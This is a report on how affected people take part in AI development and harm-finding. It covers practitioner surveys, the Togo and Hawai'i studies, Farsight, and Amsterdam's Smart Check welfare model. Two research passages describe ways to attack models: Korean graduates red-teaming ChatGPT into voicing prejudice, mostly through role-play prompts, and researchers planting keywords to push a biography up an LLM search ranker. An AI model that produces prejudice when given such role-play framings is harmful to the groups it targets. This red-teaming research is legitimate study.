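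Respondents' most common reasons for involving people were to understand stakeholders' needs (58 per cent) or concerns (52 per cent), make the product easier to use (48 per cent) and match customers' expectations (41 per cent). Only 14 per cent wanted to increase public trust, and 11 per cent wanted to give some agency to the people the system affects. When asked who decides whom to involve, respondents most often named the development team, senior executives and the company's lawyers.

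Timing also limits influence. The most common methods were testing a prototype (42 per cent) and testing ease of use (41 per cent), and both require something to test. Eight of the ten interviewees said that most outside involvement came late. None had seen a company work out a system's objective with users or affected people. Nearly all said that the company's or the customer's managers had set the objective, and only three had used outside views to check whether it was worth pursuing. The equivalent on a road project would be inviting residents to comment on the signs after the agency had settled the purpose and need statement and chosen the route.

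These figures probably overstate stakeholder involvement in the industry, because the recruitment material mentioned the topic and may have attracted people who care about it. But most respondents came from a paid survey platform that could not filter for AI practitioners directly, so the researchers relied on screening questions. The respondents were mostly men in the UK. They also described how teams develop systems, and a hospital or welfare office that buys a finished product might consult more widely or not at all.

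### Participation without influence

Critics worry that weak consultation can itself do harm. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Mona Sloane and colleagues warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation points to the people it involved as proof that a system is acceptable. They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People who label images for a training dataset participate as workers, often with little or no pay or credit. Consultation asks for opinions at certain points, while participation as justice depends on lasting relationships in which the community also benefits and has some power. A company can truthfully report that thousands of people took part in building its system even if they all took part only as workers.

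Evidence from AI companies gives this criticism some support. *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with nine practitioners at commercial AI companies and three outside experts, held between September 2022 and January 2023. The interviewees generally saw participation as a way to make AI better for society, but the study found that labs did it piecemeal, gave participants no power over decisions and changed little as a result. Twelve interviews cannot show how common this is, and the field has grown enormously since. But the interviewees were already interested in the subject or came through the researchers' contacts, so they would probably have known of good examples if their companies had any.

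Universities do not seem to do much better. Kallina and colleagues describe a review of 80 research articles on AI projects that involved outsiders. The review found that most projects gave the outsiders no influence over the core objectives.

One of Kallina's interviewees described finding and reporting significant risks to a vulnerable group, but the company didn't act. The interviewee said management was interested only in the company's reputation and would do "a bit" once bad press threatened its numbers. Involving more people would not have helped unless one of them could have made the managers respond. Nearly half the interviewees said the main difficulty was getting colleagues to act on what stakeholders had told them.

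Consultation without power is sometimes useful. A claimant who tests a letter about a suspended payment may point out that nobody could understand it, and the office may gladly rewrite it because that takes little work. Consultation is less likely to help if the claimant says that the office should not suspend payments before investigating, because that objection concerns the system's purpose, which managers have usually fixed by then. The office can record both comments, act only on the first and truthfully announce that it listened to claimants. The studies of environmental decisions suggest that this difference between commenting on details and influencing a system's purpose could matter for AI too.

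### Cost, secrecy and speed

Companies have reasons for keeping participation small, some of them good. Groves and colleagues heard that it is expensive, takes a lot of staff time and is "atomised", meaning that it happens in scattered parts of a company. Practitioners also worried about exploiting people. A lab that asks a poor community to explain how a system might hurt it is asking for skilled work, and the community may gain nothing from the product. Paying people properly reduces that problem but adds to the cost.

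The labs also had no incentive to disclose whether they used participation. Publishing what participants said gives critics a list of known problems, and showing participants an unreleased product may reveal a company's plans to competitors. Secrecy is easier to defend when openness would defeat the system's purpose. If the welfare office published the exact patterns that trigger an investigation, fraudsters could avoid them. It could still discuss with claimants whether to suspend payments during an investigation, how long one may last and how many honest households it is acceptable to flag, because none of that helps anyone cheat.

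Speed is the hardest of the three to deal with, because the most useful time to consult is before there is a product. A team that spends three months discussing the objective with affected people has nothing to sell afterward and may learn that it should build something else. Seven of the ten people Kallina and colleagues interviewed said that the results of consultation could conflict with what managers or coworkers already believed about the product, and one described pressure to "get the answers that we want". Groves's interviewees raised a further difficulty for developers of general-purpose models, which is the lack of a clear context. It is hard to pick the right people to consult before anyone knows what the model will do.

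However, these companies already spend time and money on consulting users and customers, and show them unfinished products. They seem willing to do so when the people consulted affect revenue. The law can give them a reason to consult other people too. Only 28 per cent of the survey's respondents gave legal requirements as a reason for involving stakeholders, but those who did ranked them as their second most important reason. Kallina and colleagues therefore propose a mandatory assessment at the start of development, in which a company would report how it had agreed the system's objective with affected communities. None of the four sets of rules requires this. A company could also treat the assessment as a formality unless somebody outside the company had the power to reject its report.

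## Do affected people notice AI harms that developers and experts miss?

Fairness may be reason enough to consult affected people, but the evidence suggests that they would also often tell a company about harms that its own staff and advisers would not, especially harms they know from daily life. How often is unclear, because most researchers who worked with affected people did not give experts the same task.

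### Five experts and one claimant

Suppose the invented welfare office asks five experts to look for harms in its fraud system. One harm is that honest people stop claiming because they fear being accused, and each expert has a 5 per cent chance of thinking of it. The chance that all five miss it is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent, so the panel has about a 23 per cent chance of noticing it. The office then adds a claimant, who has a 50 per cent chance of thinking of it because she knows people who have stopped claiming. These numbers are made up, but the example shows why it might matter who is on the panel.

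| Panel | Chance that somebody notices the harm |
|---|---|
| Five experts | 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23% |
| Ten experts | 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40% |
| Five experts and one claimant | 1 − (0.95⁵ × 0.5) = 61% |

The office would need 19 experts to do as well as five experts and one claimant.

To catch a harm, the office must act on it after a panel notices it. Suppose the office records everything its panels raise and acts on 80 per cent of what the five experts notice. It then catches the harm 18 per cent of the time (23% × 0.8). If it acts on only 20 per cent of what the mixed panel notices, perhaps because managers regard that panel as a formality, it catches the harm 12 per cent of the time (61% × 0.2). The mixed panel does better than the experts only if the office acts on more than about 30 per cent of what the mixed panel raises.

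The calculation also assumes that each person's chance of noticing the harm is the same whether or not the others notice it. Experts who trained in the same field and read the same papers tend to miss the same things. In the extreme case, either all of them think of the harm or none does, so the panel's chance of noticing it stays at 5 per cent however many experts the office hires. Adding the claimant would then raise it to 52.5 per cent. A panel of people with shared blind spots is therefore weaker than the formula suggests, and adding someone with different knowledge helps more. Claimants can share blind spots too, so a panel made up only of claimants would have the same problem.

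Most of the benefit in this example comes from the claimant's 50 per cent chance of thinking of the harm. If she were no more likely than an expert to think of it, adding her would raise the panel's chance of finding it only from 23 to 26 per cent. So the case for including her to find harms depends on whether affected people notice things that experts don't.

### What affected people raised

Some of the best evidence that affected people notice harms that developers and experts miss comes from Togo, where the government used machine learning and mobile phone records to decide who was eligible for cash transfers during the Covid-19 pandemic. Kahn and Kohli (2024), in *Provocation on Expertise in Social Impact Evaluations of Generative AI (and Beyond)*, describe their research on the privacy risks of using such records. Specialists in privacy and development had written about surveillance,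 consent and the risk that someone could identify people from their records. People in rural Togo worried about the data reaching people close to them, such as a spouse, the rest of the household or the village. A list of calls could cause serious trouble at home even if it meant nothing to a government analyst.

The comparison is slightly uneven because the researchers interviewed the villagers but took the specialists' views from published work. The wording of the questions may also have affected the answers. Kahn, who did the fieldwork, began by asking people to imagine good and bad uses of phone data, and often got blank stares. The team then used pictures and stories to explain what the records contained, and asked people how they would feel if a spouse, their household, the village, the government or researchers had the records. Mentioning spouses likely prompted answers about them,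 but the question also mentioned the government, and the villagers still raised different concerns from the specialists. The difference is probably real, though the interviews can't show how large it is.

Kahn and Kohli compare the problem to designing an aeroplane, where passengers know whether the seats are comfortable and engineers know whether the structure will hold. They don't claim that the villagers were right and the specialists wrong. They also point out that nearly 60 specialists from industry, universities, civil society and government drew up a framework for evaluating the social impact of generative AI, but that people who live with the effects were not among them. Kahn's work in Togo suggests that such a framework may need new categories for changes in personal relationships and community life. A reviewer who follows the framework carefully can still miss a harm that it has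 no category for.

Another kind of evidence comes from red-teaming, in which people try to make an AI system behave harmfully to find its faults. The STAR study (2024) took into account whether testers belonged to the group that a stereotype targets. Members of the group rated the same conversation as more harmful than outsiders did, according to Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*. Because members and outsiders judged the same material, the comparison is fairer than the one from Togo. But it shows how seriously people take a harm they are shown, not whether they would find it themselves, and outsiders are not necessarily experts.

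Kim and colleagues asked affected people to find the harm themselves. The 20 participants had studied at South Korean universities outside Seoul, whose graduates many Koreans regard as inferior. Each had 45 minutes to try to get a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, to express that prejudice. Several drew on their own experience. One, a private tutor, had heard that parents in a competitive neighbourhood wanted only tutors from prestigious universities, so he asked the chatbot to play a parent who interviews a tutor from a regional university and then calls a friend to talk about him. The participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 of them successful.

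An outsider might never have thought of that phone call, but no outsiders attempted the task, so nobody knows whether they would have done worse. The participants also had prompt templates to adapt. Their most common method was to tell the chatbot to play a prejudiced character, which worked in 26 of 37 attempts. But a chatbot that insults graduates when told to play a snob may not do so when helping an employer sort job applications. The study is good evidence that people can turn their experience of discrimination into tests, but weaker evidence about the harm ordinary users would encounter.

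Local knowledge can reveal harm in an answer that contains no obvious error. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (Zhao, Cha and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ChatGPT's account of Captain Cook and Hawai'i. In that account, the islanders at first welcomed Cook, tensions grew, and the visit ended with his death. It left out that he had tried to kidnap the island's ruling chief and that his crew brought diseases that killed thousands of Hawaiians. A fact-checker looking only for false statements might pass the answer, but the omissions matter in Hawai'i's public schools, which have a duty to teach Hawaiian culture.

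Zhao and colleagues held four workshops with 22 public school teachers on O'ahu to design tools for checking such answers. The teachers wanted to trace where a claim came from, which they connected with the importance of genealogy in Hawaiian culture, and to see whether an answer reflected Western accounts or Native Hawaiian experience. A general-purpose checking tool might show sources without showing any of this. But a historian of Hawai'i would presumably also have noticed the omissions about Cook, so in this case the developer may need someone who knows the place, whether or not the system affects that person.

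Expertise and experience are even harder to separate in *Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026), because all 16 participants were queer and had technical backgrounds in AI. At a workshop during a 2025 AI conference, they split into four groups, and each group spent 30 minutes analysing one scenario: a therapy chatbot for queer youth, a free chatbot funded by personalised advertising, a system that removes sexually explicit images, or the work of people who label hateful content for training. The advertising chatbot group pointed out that someone who confides a gambling problem could be shown casino promotions. The therapy chatbot group worried that transcripts from a narrow set of therapists would reproduce the attitudes that had driven queer people away from therapy, but acknowledged that the chatbot might be better than nothing for someone who can't safely see a therapist.

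All four groups traced harms to how developers had defined the problem and collected the data. For the image system, participants wanted to know who had decided what "sexually explicit" meant. The equivalent on a road project is to question the purpose and need statement. But all the groups used the same worksheet, which asked about each stage of development, and Pranav and colleagues acknowledge that this may have steered the groups towards similar answers.

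They also acknowledge that they did not compare the workshop with an ordinary technical audit, so they can't show that it found harms such an audit would miss. The harms it found were consistent with patterns already in the research literature, so at least some experts knew about them. The workshop may still be useful, because the team building a particular chatbot may not know about a harm that is well known to researchers.

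A direct test would give affected people and experts the same system, instructions and time, have each group list the harms it finds, and have judges compare the lists without knowing who wrote them. The Togo research comes closest among studies of systems that governments have used, but only one of the two groups did the task. STAR kept the material the same but compared insiders with outsiders, not affected people with experts. The studies with Korean, Hawaiian and queer participants had no expert group for comparison.

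### Lay people are not always affected people

Several researchers have recruited members of the public, who are easier to recruit than people whom a particular system affects. In *Crowdsourcing Impacts*, Barnett and Diakopoulos (2022) recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The workers read short descriptions of algorithms that US government bodies used, rated how far they agreed that each could harm society, and explained why. After removing poor answers, the researchers used a statistical model to help sort the remaining 2,560 explanations, which covered 745 algorithms, into 21 topics.

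A single reviewer's explanation covered three topics on average. Two reviewers together covered 5, three covered 6.5, four covered 7.8 and five covered 8.7. Five reviewers would have covered 15 if each had added three new topics, but people repeat one another, so each extra reviewer adds less. This is an example of the independence problem. Some of the added topics were still useful. One algorithm picked out factories for inspection, and reviewers realised that if it closed factories unnecessarily, workers could lose their jobs and health insurance and their mental health could suffer.

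The topic count exaggerates how many harms the crowd found, because it includes a favourable opinion of the algorithm and subjects such as education. Only three topics were concerns about the algorithm itself (bias, privacy and harmful results), and each extra reviewer added about 0.3 of these. Barnett and Diakopoulos also compared the topics with an established list of ethical concerns. They found that the crowd had not clearly raised the difficulty of understanding how an algorithm reaches its results, its potential to transform society, or who is responsible when it goes wrong. The researchers had not asked about responsibility, so its absence is weak evidence that the workers could not have noticed it.

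The crowd workers' views on fraud detection show why lay people can't simply stand in for affected people. Ratings whose explanations mentioned fraud prevention averaged 3.9 on a scale where 5 meant complete disagreement that an algorithm could harm society. One worker thought that "everyone would be glad" to hear of efforts to prevent fraud, but an honest claimant whose payments had stopped during an investigation might not be. The welfare office may learn more about that harm from a few people who have claimed benefits than from a hundred who never have.

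### What the public names and what experts rank highest

In *Particip-AI*, Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) asked 295 people in the United States to imagine uses for present and future AI, choose one, and describe how its misuse or failure could hurt people. They recruited roughly equal numbers from five ethnic categories and two age groups, and compared the answers with experts' published lists of harms. Some harms that participants described, including a loss of trust in institutions such as medicine, were missing from those lists or less detailed there. Participants seldom mentioned environmental damage or the treatment of the workers who label training data, both of which appear on expert lists.

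*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent expert opinion. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing others' reasoning. In late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 risks over the next five years. The table compares the five risks they rated most severe with the five harms that the public most often expected from misuse or unintended effects.

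| Harms the public named most often (share of answers) | Risks experts rated most severe (average out of 5) |
|---|---|
| Personal financial harm, such as losing a job (16.3%) | AI with dangerous capabilities (3.49) |
| Manipulation (12.9%) | Competition that encourages unsafe releases (3.49) |
| Damage to the wider economy (12.9%) | Weapons and cyberattacks (3.49) |
| Physical harm (12.9%) | Concentration of power (3.47) |
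| Misinformation (12.5%) | False or misleading information (3.44) |

The public and the experts both listed false information as a concern. Otherwise, the public mostly named harms to individuals, while the experts worried more about harms to a country or the world. The order within each column matters little, because the experts' top five scores are almost equal and GPT-4, an AI model, categorised about three-quarters of the public's answers.

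Much of the contrast probably comes from the questions. Mun and colleagues asked how a particular use would affect individuals. Saeri and colleagues gave experts a ready-made list of risks and a severity scale whose top level meant, for example, more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. A harm that makes many people's lives somewhat worse scores low on such a scale. Relying too heavily on AI, or using it unsafely, came 20th out of 24 for severity, but eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that most concerned them. The experts had therefore noticed this harm, though the severity ranking alone might suggest otherwise. Among members of the public asked about misuse, 9.5 per cent raised overreliance.

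The experts' list also has limited use for reviewing a single deployment. A welfare office can't do much about competition between AI companies, but it can check whether its system pushes honest people into debt. So it needs people who understand benefits, including claimants, more than someone who can estimate the risk from AI-designed weapons. Someone still has to assess that risk, and asking the public what might go wrong with a meal planner or a tutor probably won't be enough to do it.

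Mun and colleagues also asked participants what would happen if nobody developed the AI use they had chosen, the equivalent of a road project's no-build alternative. Participants expected less dependence on technology (26.4 per cent), more secure jobs (17.6 per cent) and more contact between people (13.2 per cent). Testing the system for errors would not reveal these benefits, because they come from what the system would replace. Most participants (83 per cent) still wanted their chosen use to go ahead. Their opinions were more closely related to the harm they expected without it than to the harm they expected from it, so a review that covers only the system's faults may miss much of what people care about.

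### A manipulation that users missed

People can overlook a serious problem with a system they use regularly. For *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026), Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues held three workshops at the University of Glasgow in which 21 participants examined a search engine the researchers had built from Wikipedia articles. One version ranked articles by matching keywords, and another used a language model to judge which articles fitted the query's meaning.

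When the language-model version returned a list of famous doctors, the participants readily commented that most were European and asked whether they were all men. They also asked where the articles came from and how users could report a bad result. These concerns are reasonable, and an engineer who measures only whether results are relevant could miss them.

The researchers then planted a fault by adding the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to the title and summary of a biography of Helen Keaney, which raised it from 17th place into the top five results for the painkiller Tylenol. They showed participants only five results, partly to make the manipulation easier to spot. Participants accepted the ranking as genuine at first, and became suspicious only after the facilitators repeatedly prompted them to look more closely. They seem to have trusted the language model because its earlier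 results had been sensible.

This kind of shared blind spot makes the simple probability formula overestimate the chance that someone will notice a fault. Recruiting 20 more users with the same trust in the system might not have raised that chance by much. Rezk and colleagues did not give the task to experts, who might have missed the biography too, and one planted fault can't show how often users miss things in general. But planting faults is a good way to compare groups, because the researchers know what there is to find. A welfare office could add a known error to a test copy of its system, with no real claims in it, and see whether caseworkers, claimants or outside experts find it first.

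### Would a better prompt do as well?

Perhaps developers overlook harms mainly because nobody asks them to think about them. If so, a company could ask its own staff better questions instead of recruiting affected people. *FARSIGHT* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence for this. Its tool, Farsight, works alongside the software people use to write instructions for a language model. It shows news reports about failures of similar systems, and uses a language model to suggest who might use the new system, whom it might affect and how it might harm them.

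The researchers tested Farsight on 42 people at Google who had experience writing instructions for AI models. Each participant first spent up to ten minutes listing possible harms from an email summariser, without help. They then considered a system for detecting toxic comments, with 14 people using Farsight, 14 using a simpler version called Farsight Lite, and 14 using a written guide that combined two existing methods. Finally, they all listed harms from an article summariser, again without help.

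| Help in the middle task | Average change in the number of harms listed unaided |
|---|---|
| Farsight | +2.42 |
| Farsight Lite | +3.00 |
| Existing written guide | −0.14 |

No affected people took part in the study, but participants who had used either version of Farsight listed more harms afterwards, when they no longer had the tool. Before using it, most started from technical failures such as a wrong summary. Afterwards, more of them considered how people would use the system, and those who had used the full version became much more likely to consider people who would never use the system themselves. One participant described moving from protecting the company to thinking about the people who would use the product.

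The low starting point helps explain the improvement. In an earlier design study with ten people at Google, none of the six without expertise in responsible AI said they usually thought about harm while writing instructions. A company can probably gain a good deal just by getting its developers to think about harm. But the written guide did not increase the number of harms people identified, so not just any form will work, which should worry governments whose main safeguard is a questionnaire.

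Wang and colleagues did not find that the additional harms were more likely or more severe. Seven people, including four of the paper's authors, rated the harms, with three people rating each one. Their ratings agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance, so the test was a poor way to detect a change in quality. None of the raters was there to represent the people a system might hurt, and the researchers say that ideally such people, or specialists in the relevant field, would have taken part.

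Developers also decided which of the tool's suggestions to keep. For a mathematics tutoring app, Farsight suggested that students who did not use it might feel left behind. Some participants thought this was important, while others did not accept that an app could harm people who didn't use it. A developer who doesn't consider a suggested outcome harmful will leave it off the list. A student without access to the app might have argued for keeping this one.

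Participants in the other studies were prompted too, the villagers in Togo with pictures and stories, the Korean participants with templates, and the queer participants with worksheets. Some of what they found must be due to good prompts, just as some of Farsight's effect is. To separate the effect of the prompt from that of being affected, researchers would need to compare experts and affected people, each with and without the same prompt. If prompted experts produced everything that prompted affected people did, a company could rely on experts with the prompt to find harms, although it might still owe affected people a say for other reasons.

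The harms people expect from a biased AI system can also depend on where it is used. In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025) wrote short scenarios in which a particular bias, such as training data that leaves out part of the population, affects someone in a particular role. They then asked human participants and a language model which harms might follow. The links between biases and harms in the answers differed between medical diagnosis and hiring. Reviewers should therefore ask about the specific hospital or employer, since a general question about bias could lead them to the wrong harms. However, the answers only show which harms seem plausible. They don't show which harms would occur or which ones experts would miss.

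A company could also use both a good prompt and a claimant. If a prompt raised each expert's chance of noticing the harm from 5 to 10 per cent, the chance that at least one of the five would notice it would rise from 23 to 41 per cent. Adding the claimant would raise it to 70 per cent. Farsight can't show whether a prompt could realistically double each expert's chance, because the researchers counted harms without a complete list to compare them with. But a company with a good prompt still gains from including people who know something its experts don't.

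### How many people to ask, and what it costs them

A single claimant can't notice everything that matters to claimants. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (Cha, 2026) argues that members of the same group can reasonably disagree about whether an output is harmful, and that consulting only a few representatives may hide those disagreements. A person may also change their mind. Someone might at first enjoy a chatbot's recommendations of food from their culture and later find them stereotyped.

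In the welfare panel example, suppose half of the system's harms affect people with irregular incomes and the other half affect disabled people. A claimant has a 50 per cent chance of noticing a harm to her own group, but only a 5 per cent chance, the same as an expert's, of noticing a harm to the other group. Five experts and one claimant would then notice an average of 44 per cent of the harms, down from the original 61 per cent. Adding a second claimant from the same group would raise that to 55 per cent, while adding one from the other group would raise it to 63 per cent. So it is better to recruit people with different experiences than to add more people like those already on the panel.

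Recruiting more red-teamers also means asking more people to do work that can distress them. Kim and colleagues measured the mood of their 20 red-teamers before and after the session and found that distress and negative feelings rose sharply. The participants also became more conscious of the stigma attached to their universities, and their regard for their group fell, but their individual self-esteem did not change significantly. The researchers recommended follow-up support for five people because of their reactions, including one whose heart pounded and who began to accept the chatbot's insults passively.

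The study had no comparison group, and the researchers took the second measurements soon after the task, so it can't show how long the effects last. Participants who put in more effort tended to lose more self-esteem, although with 20 people that pattern could easily be a coincidence. Many also valued the experience and felt they were protecting others like themselves. Of the 20, 14 wanted more time, but a company could not fairly treat that willingness as proof that the work is harmless.

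Cha warns that if AI systems learn what hurts each user from that user's own corrections, people from marginalised groups will have to make more corrections and reveal more about themselves than everyone else. Pay can also be unequal. The Korean participants received $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours, or about $15 to $19 an hour. The Google staff who tested Farsight received gift cards or charity credits worth about $41 for an hour, and did not have to read insults about themselves. The comparison is rough because wages differ between the two countries.

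Kim and colleagues warned applicants about the content, watched for signs of distress, let people stop at any time and offered free counselling. They turned away seven applicants whose answers to a screening questionnaire suggested a risk of reviving past trauma. That was probably right, but it may have excluded some of the people whom the prejudice had hurt most. Interviews could be a gentler way to include them. The villagers in Togo explained what they feared from their phone records without anyone first exposing their secrets.

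## When affected people object to an AI system, does the decision change?

A panel achieves little if the organisation ignores the harms it notices. Amsterdam asked welfare recipients about a model for detecting incorrect benefit claims. They objected, but the city still tried the model on real applicants before dropping it. The case is unusually well documented, and journalists later obtained the model and much of the evidence, so outsiders can check the city's account.

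### The Smart Check model

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city policy adviser's figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint report by three news organisations.

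In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworker's initial screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of its investigations. It also expected to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. Officials had reason to be careful because the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

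The model used 15 pieces of information about each applicant. *Researchworthiness*, the system's official public entry in the Algorithm Register, groups them under home address, housing situation, previous benefits, assets and income. The version the city tried on real applicants left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and chose a type of algorithm that lets staff see how it arrives at a score. Any application that scored above 0.56 went to an enforcement officer, who checked whether it needed investigating. Other staff then investigated and made the final decision.

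The training data reflected the judgement of earlier caseworkers, including any prejudice. It also overrepresented suspicious cases. According to Lighthouse Reports' account of its methods, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half of the training cases counted as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people.

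### The welfare recipients' advice

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. In autumn 2021, city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people, including benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. Staff held two more meetings with the council, but in March 2022 it advised the city to stop.

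In *Slimme Check*, an account written for the city's research platform, Goelzer (2024) describes three objections. The council considered it discriminatory to treat characteristics such as year of birth as signs of fraud. It thought processing so much personal data to find a few irregularities was disproportionate. It also objected that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

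The council estimated that about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, the city would process the data of 1,000 applicants to find 30 cases of fraud. Officials could reply that the model also looked for honest mistakes that might leave people in debt, and that caseworkers already screened everyone. But a bias test could not determine whether the search was justified.

The developers removed age and reduced the number of variables, then continued the project. The council had caught one harm, but its main demand had no effect at the time. As in the companies that Kallina and colleagues studied, changing a detail was easier than changing the purpose. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have supported the project, because its members had "too much emotion" about the benefits system.

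### Correcting one bias

In May 2022 the city tested the model on about 11 months of recent applications. Investigators rechecked the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, tended to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women more often.

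The objections Goelzer describes do not mention this pattern, and the council's members could hardly have found it from their own experience. An applicant may know that an investigation was unjustified, but not how often this happens to other groups.

Even with the results, the city had to decide what counted as fair. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
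|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share flagged among those not worth investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants fared worse on the last. The model flagged about 35 of every 100 Dutch applicants and was wrong about 14 of those flagged, or two-fifths. It flagged about 53 of every 100 non-Dutch applicants and was wrong about 18 of those flagged, or a third. If investigators find problems more often in one group than another, reducing the gap on one measure generally widens it on another. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants wrongly flagged, so that each group would bear the same burden of needless investigations. This was a value judgement, like a road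 agency's choice to measure drivers' delay, and affected people could have had a say in it.

The team then gave more weight in the training data to Western applicants whose cases had merited investigation and to non-Western applicants whose cases had not, and less weight to the rest. The model thus learned a weaker link between suspicion and the circumstances common among non-Western applicants. When the team retested it on the old applications, the two groups had almost the same share of wrongful flags. But the bias against men remained, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened.

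Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal averages could hide unfairness to smaller groups, such as women with a migration background. He also opposed any use of data about past behaviour to judge people in this way. The city, however, stated in its register entry that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost every sensitive characteristic, and internal tests had shown a 20 per cent improvement in accuracy.

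### What happened with real applicants

The city ran nearly 1,600 applications through the model in a live pilot in 2023. The sources give start dates ranging from March to June, and they differ on how well the pilot went.

| Question | City's account (Goelzer) | Journalists' account (Lighthouse Reports) |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model work better than caseworkers? | It appeared to | It was hardly any better at finding cases worth investigating |
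| Did it reduce needless suspicion? | Yes, there were fewer false positives | No, investigations mostly increased |
| Was it biased? | The analysis was inconclusive | Yes, against women and Dutch nationals |

The journalists' version is more detailed, and they published their code. But privacy law prevented the city from giving them individual records, so they sent their tests to officials, who ran them and returned totals. The city also failed to reproduce some of its own earlier results exactly. The city's claim about accuracy is hard to assess because Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced caseworkers' screening during the pilot. If so, nobody could compare the two on the same applications. But the Pulitzer Center's article describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model.

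The two accounts of bias are easier to reconcile. Lighthouse Reports found that the model was 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and that the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men and 98 of the 800 women. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15 per cent of the time. The city could reasonably call that result inconclusive, but the result would not show that the model was fair.

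Lighthouse Reports suspects that the model flagged too many people because the threshold was too low, which the city could easily have fixed. Lighthouse Reports could not readily explain why the bias had reversed. In the first test, on old applications, the model had wrongly flagged mostly men and non-Dutch applicants, but in the pilot, on new applications, it wrongly flagged mostly women and Dutch applicants.

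### What ended the project

In early November 2023 de Zwart recommended that the city stop using the model. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot, although members of the team wanted about another year to improve the model. He said he did so because the city could not rule out unintended discrimination with certainty. After a presentation of the evaluation and a technical session, the elected city council agreed on 17 April 2024 that the city should not extend the pilot or develop the model further.

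The objections in principle had not been enough. Groot Wassink acted 20 months after the Participation Council gave its advice. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (October 2023), the city executive's reply to the regional audit office, called a ban on algorithms undesirable and unnecessary. Groot Wassink based his decision on the pilot's evidence of possible discrimination. If the pilot had shown equal error rates and better accuracy, the project would probably have continued, even though the Participation Council's argument about proportionality would have been just as strong.

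Measurement alone doesn't explain the decision either, because when the May 2022 test found a serious bias, the team adjusted the model. By late 2023 politicians were paying attention. The elected council had learned of the project only in March that year, and Groot Wassink later told it that other parties would rightly have criticised him for going ahead with a heavily biased algorithm. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes officials killing the project "as political pressure mounted". Goelzer gives the Participation Council some credit because the elected council shared its concerns. The welfare recipients may well have made bias harder to excuse, but the shared concerns don't prove that the recipients influenced the vote.

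Stopping also had drawbacks. The city had already spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on Deloitte, and it went back to relying on caseworkers its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. It promised a report on human bias but postponed it several times. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process discriminated and said the group had always said so. Stopping a project on Paris Pike similarly left people exposed to an existing danger.

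### Forty campaigns against algorithms

Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 systems that critics wanted organisations to abandon. They searched research articles and three databases of AI incidents, consulted experts and looked for cases outside the United States and Europe. They then selected cases from different fields with enough public documentation to construct a timeline. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the 40, counting any system that at least one user had dropped.

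The 40 cases can show how campaigns succeed, but that 60 per cent is not a success rate for objections, because quiet complaints that organisations ignored would rarely have entered the sample. Suppose people object to 1,000 systems and organisations abandon 50. If researchers hear about 40 of those 50, but only 28 of the other 950, abandonment will appear to follow 59 per cent of objections when the true figure is 5 per cent. Many systems also escape scrutiny. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there have been comparatively few independent evaluations of working government systems in employment and welfare.

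In some cases, critics first had to discover that the system existed. Pittsburgh began a predictive policing pilot in February 2017, and the public learned of it in October 2018, when the researchers involved published a paper. Students then filed records requests and collected 3,600 signatures. In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, the city said the pilot had ended. The city council banned the technology that September.

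Campaigns against products that people used directly moved faster. In May 2023 an activist posted screenshots of a chatbot run by the US National Eating Disorders Association giving advice that could trigger an eating disorder. An executive accused her of lying, but two days later the association announced it would shut the chatbot down. Anyone could open the chatbot and check her claim, whereas people scored by the police or a welfare office may never see their scores.

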